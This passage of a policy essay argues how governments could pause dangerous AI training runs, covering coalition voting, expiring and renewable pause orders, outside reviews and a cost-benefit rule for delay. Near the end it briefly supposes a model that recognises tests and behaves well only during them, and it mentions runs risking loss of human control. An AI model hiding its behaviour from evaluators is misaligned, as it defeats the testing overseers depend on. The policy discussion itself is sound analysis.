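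The government should extend the pause to every comparable run. If only the laboratory that reported the danger had to stop, its competitors would catch up, and the next laboratory to find a danger would keep quiet about it. The fairest way to decide which runs are comparable would be by the models' measured abilities, not their owners' nationality. The government may have little time to measure them, so it could start by pausing runs of similar size and exempt any that passed the tests.

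If six months are available, ordinary people from many countries could take part. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people by lot to reflect the world's population. The members deliberated online for 68 hours over eleven weeks. A group that small can't vote on humanity's behalf, and organisers influence what it hears, but governments would have to answer its objections in public.

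An irreversible act, such as letting the run go past the point where people might lose control, becomes defensible only in the six-month window. Even then, the laboratory's own government shouldn't permit it alone. A coalition should decide by two majorities, one of host states and one of the rest, as under an adapted Montreal Protocol. The permission should cover only the version the testers examined and end after 90 days if the laboratory hasn't used it. The states have to do their checking beforehand because the consequences of a restart can't be undone.

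The scheme's weakness is that the laboratory estimates the window. It could say six months when it has three days, and then the pause would come too late. Governments should therefore treat any estimate as the longest likely time and make the first pause immediate, however long the window.

### End dates and later reviews

A power can outlast its end date. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. WHO's committee met 15 times before the COVID-19 emergency ended in May 2023, but the disease was still killing people during that time.

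Renewal is a better safeguard if it gets harder each time. A cabinet could impose the first 30-day pause, but only the legislature could extend it to six months, and only a body that included foreign governments could extend it further. Each renewal would also need new evidence. However, a laboratory could wait for the order to expire, or a legislature could fail to agree while the model was still dangerous, so the original order should specify what happens if no one votes. A reasonable default is to end the general pause but keep any training run that has failed a safety test stopped until it passes.

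The order should also name its reviewers and require the laboratory to keep the model, its logs and the test results. A review can improve a procedure even when it finds no misconduct. During the swine flu pandemic, WHO kept the names of most of its emergency committee members secret. An outside review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy, and WHO published the names of its COVID-19 committee from the start. For the California case, reviewers should ask whether the laboratory could have reported earlier. If so, the laboratory itself caused the short window and should face a penalty even if its warning was right.

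### People harmed by waiting

A pause can also kill people, and its victims are harder to identify than those of an accident. Moderna finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December, when the official death toll had reached about 1.7 million. Some of those people would have lived if the trials had been faster. But in 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped after hundreds developed a paralysing illness. The vaccinations already given could not be reversed. Waiting is justified only if it produces evidence that might change the decision.

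This can be written as a rule. Suppose there is a probability p that a run would end in disaster and kill H people, that another month of tests would catch a share t of such disasters, and that if the run is safe, a month's delay costs c lives. Another month is worthwhile if

p × t × H > (1 − p) × c

The total benefit of the model doesn't appear, because a pause gives up only the part lost during the delay.

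This rule can justify a pause even on a very optimistic view of AI. About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI eventually prevents a tenth of those deaths, and each month's pause postpones that by a month, c is about 500,000. If the disaster kills all 8.2 billion people and a month of tests catches half of the dangerous runs, another month is worthwhile whenever p is above about 1 in 8,200. If the tests catch only one dangerous run in a hundred, p has to be above about 1 in 165.

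The same arithmetic shows why a pause needs an end date. Suppose p starts at 1% and each month's tests find nothing wrong. The odds of disaster then halve every month, and the rule justifies seven months of testing but not an eighth. These inputs are invented, and the pause would be longer if we also counted the people who would never be born after an extinction. If the model can recognise a test and behave well during it, a month of clean tests is weak evidence of safety. In that case t may be close to zero, and the testers need a better method before they ask for more time.

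Patients waiting for a treatment are entitled to ask what each extra month is for, and a thirty-day hearing should include them. They may disagree with the people who would be exposed to the restart, and both groups include people in countries that host no laboratory.
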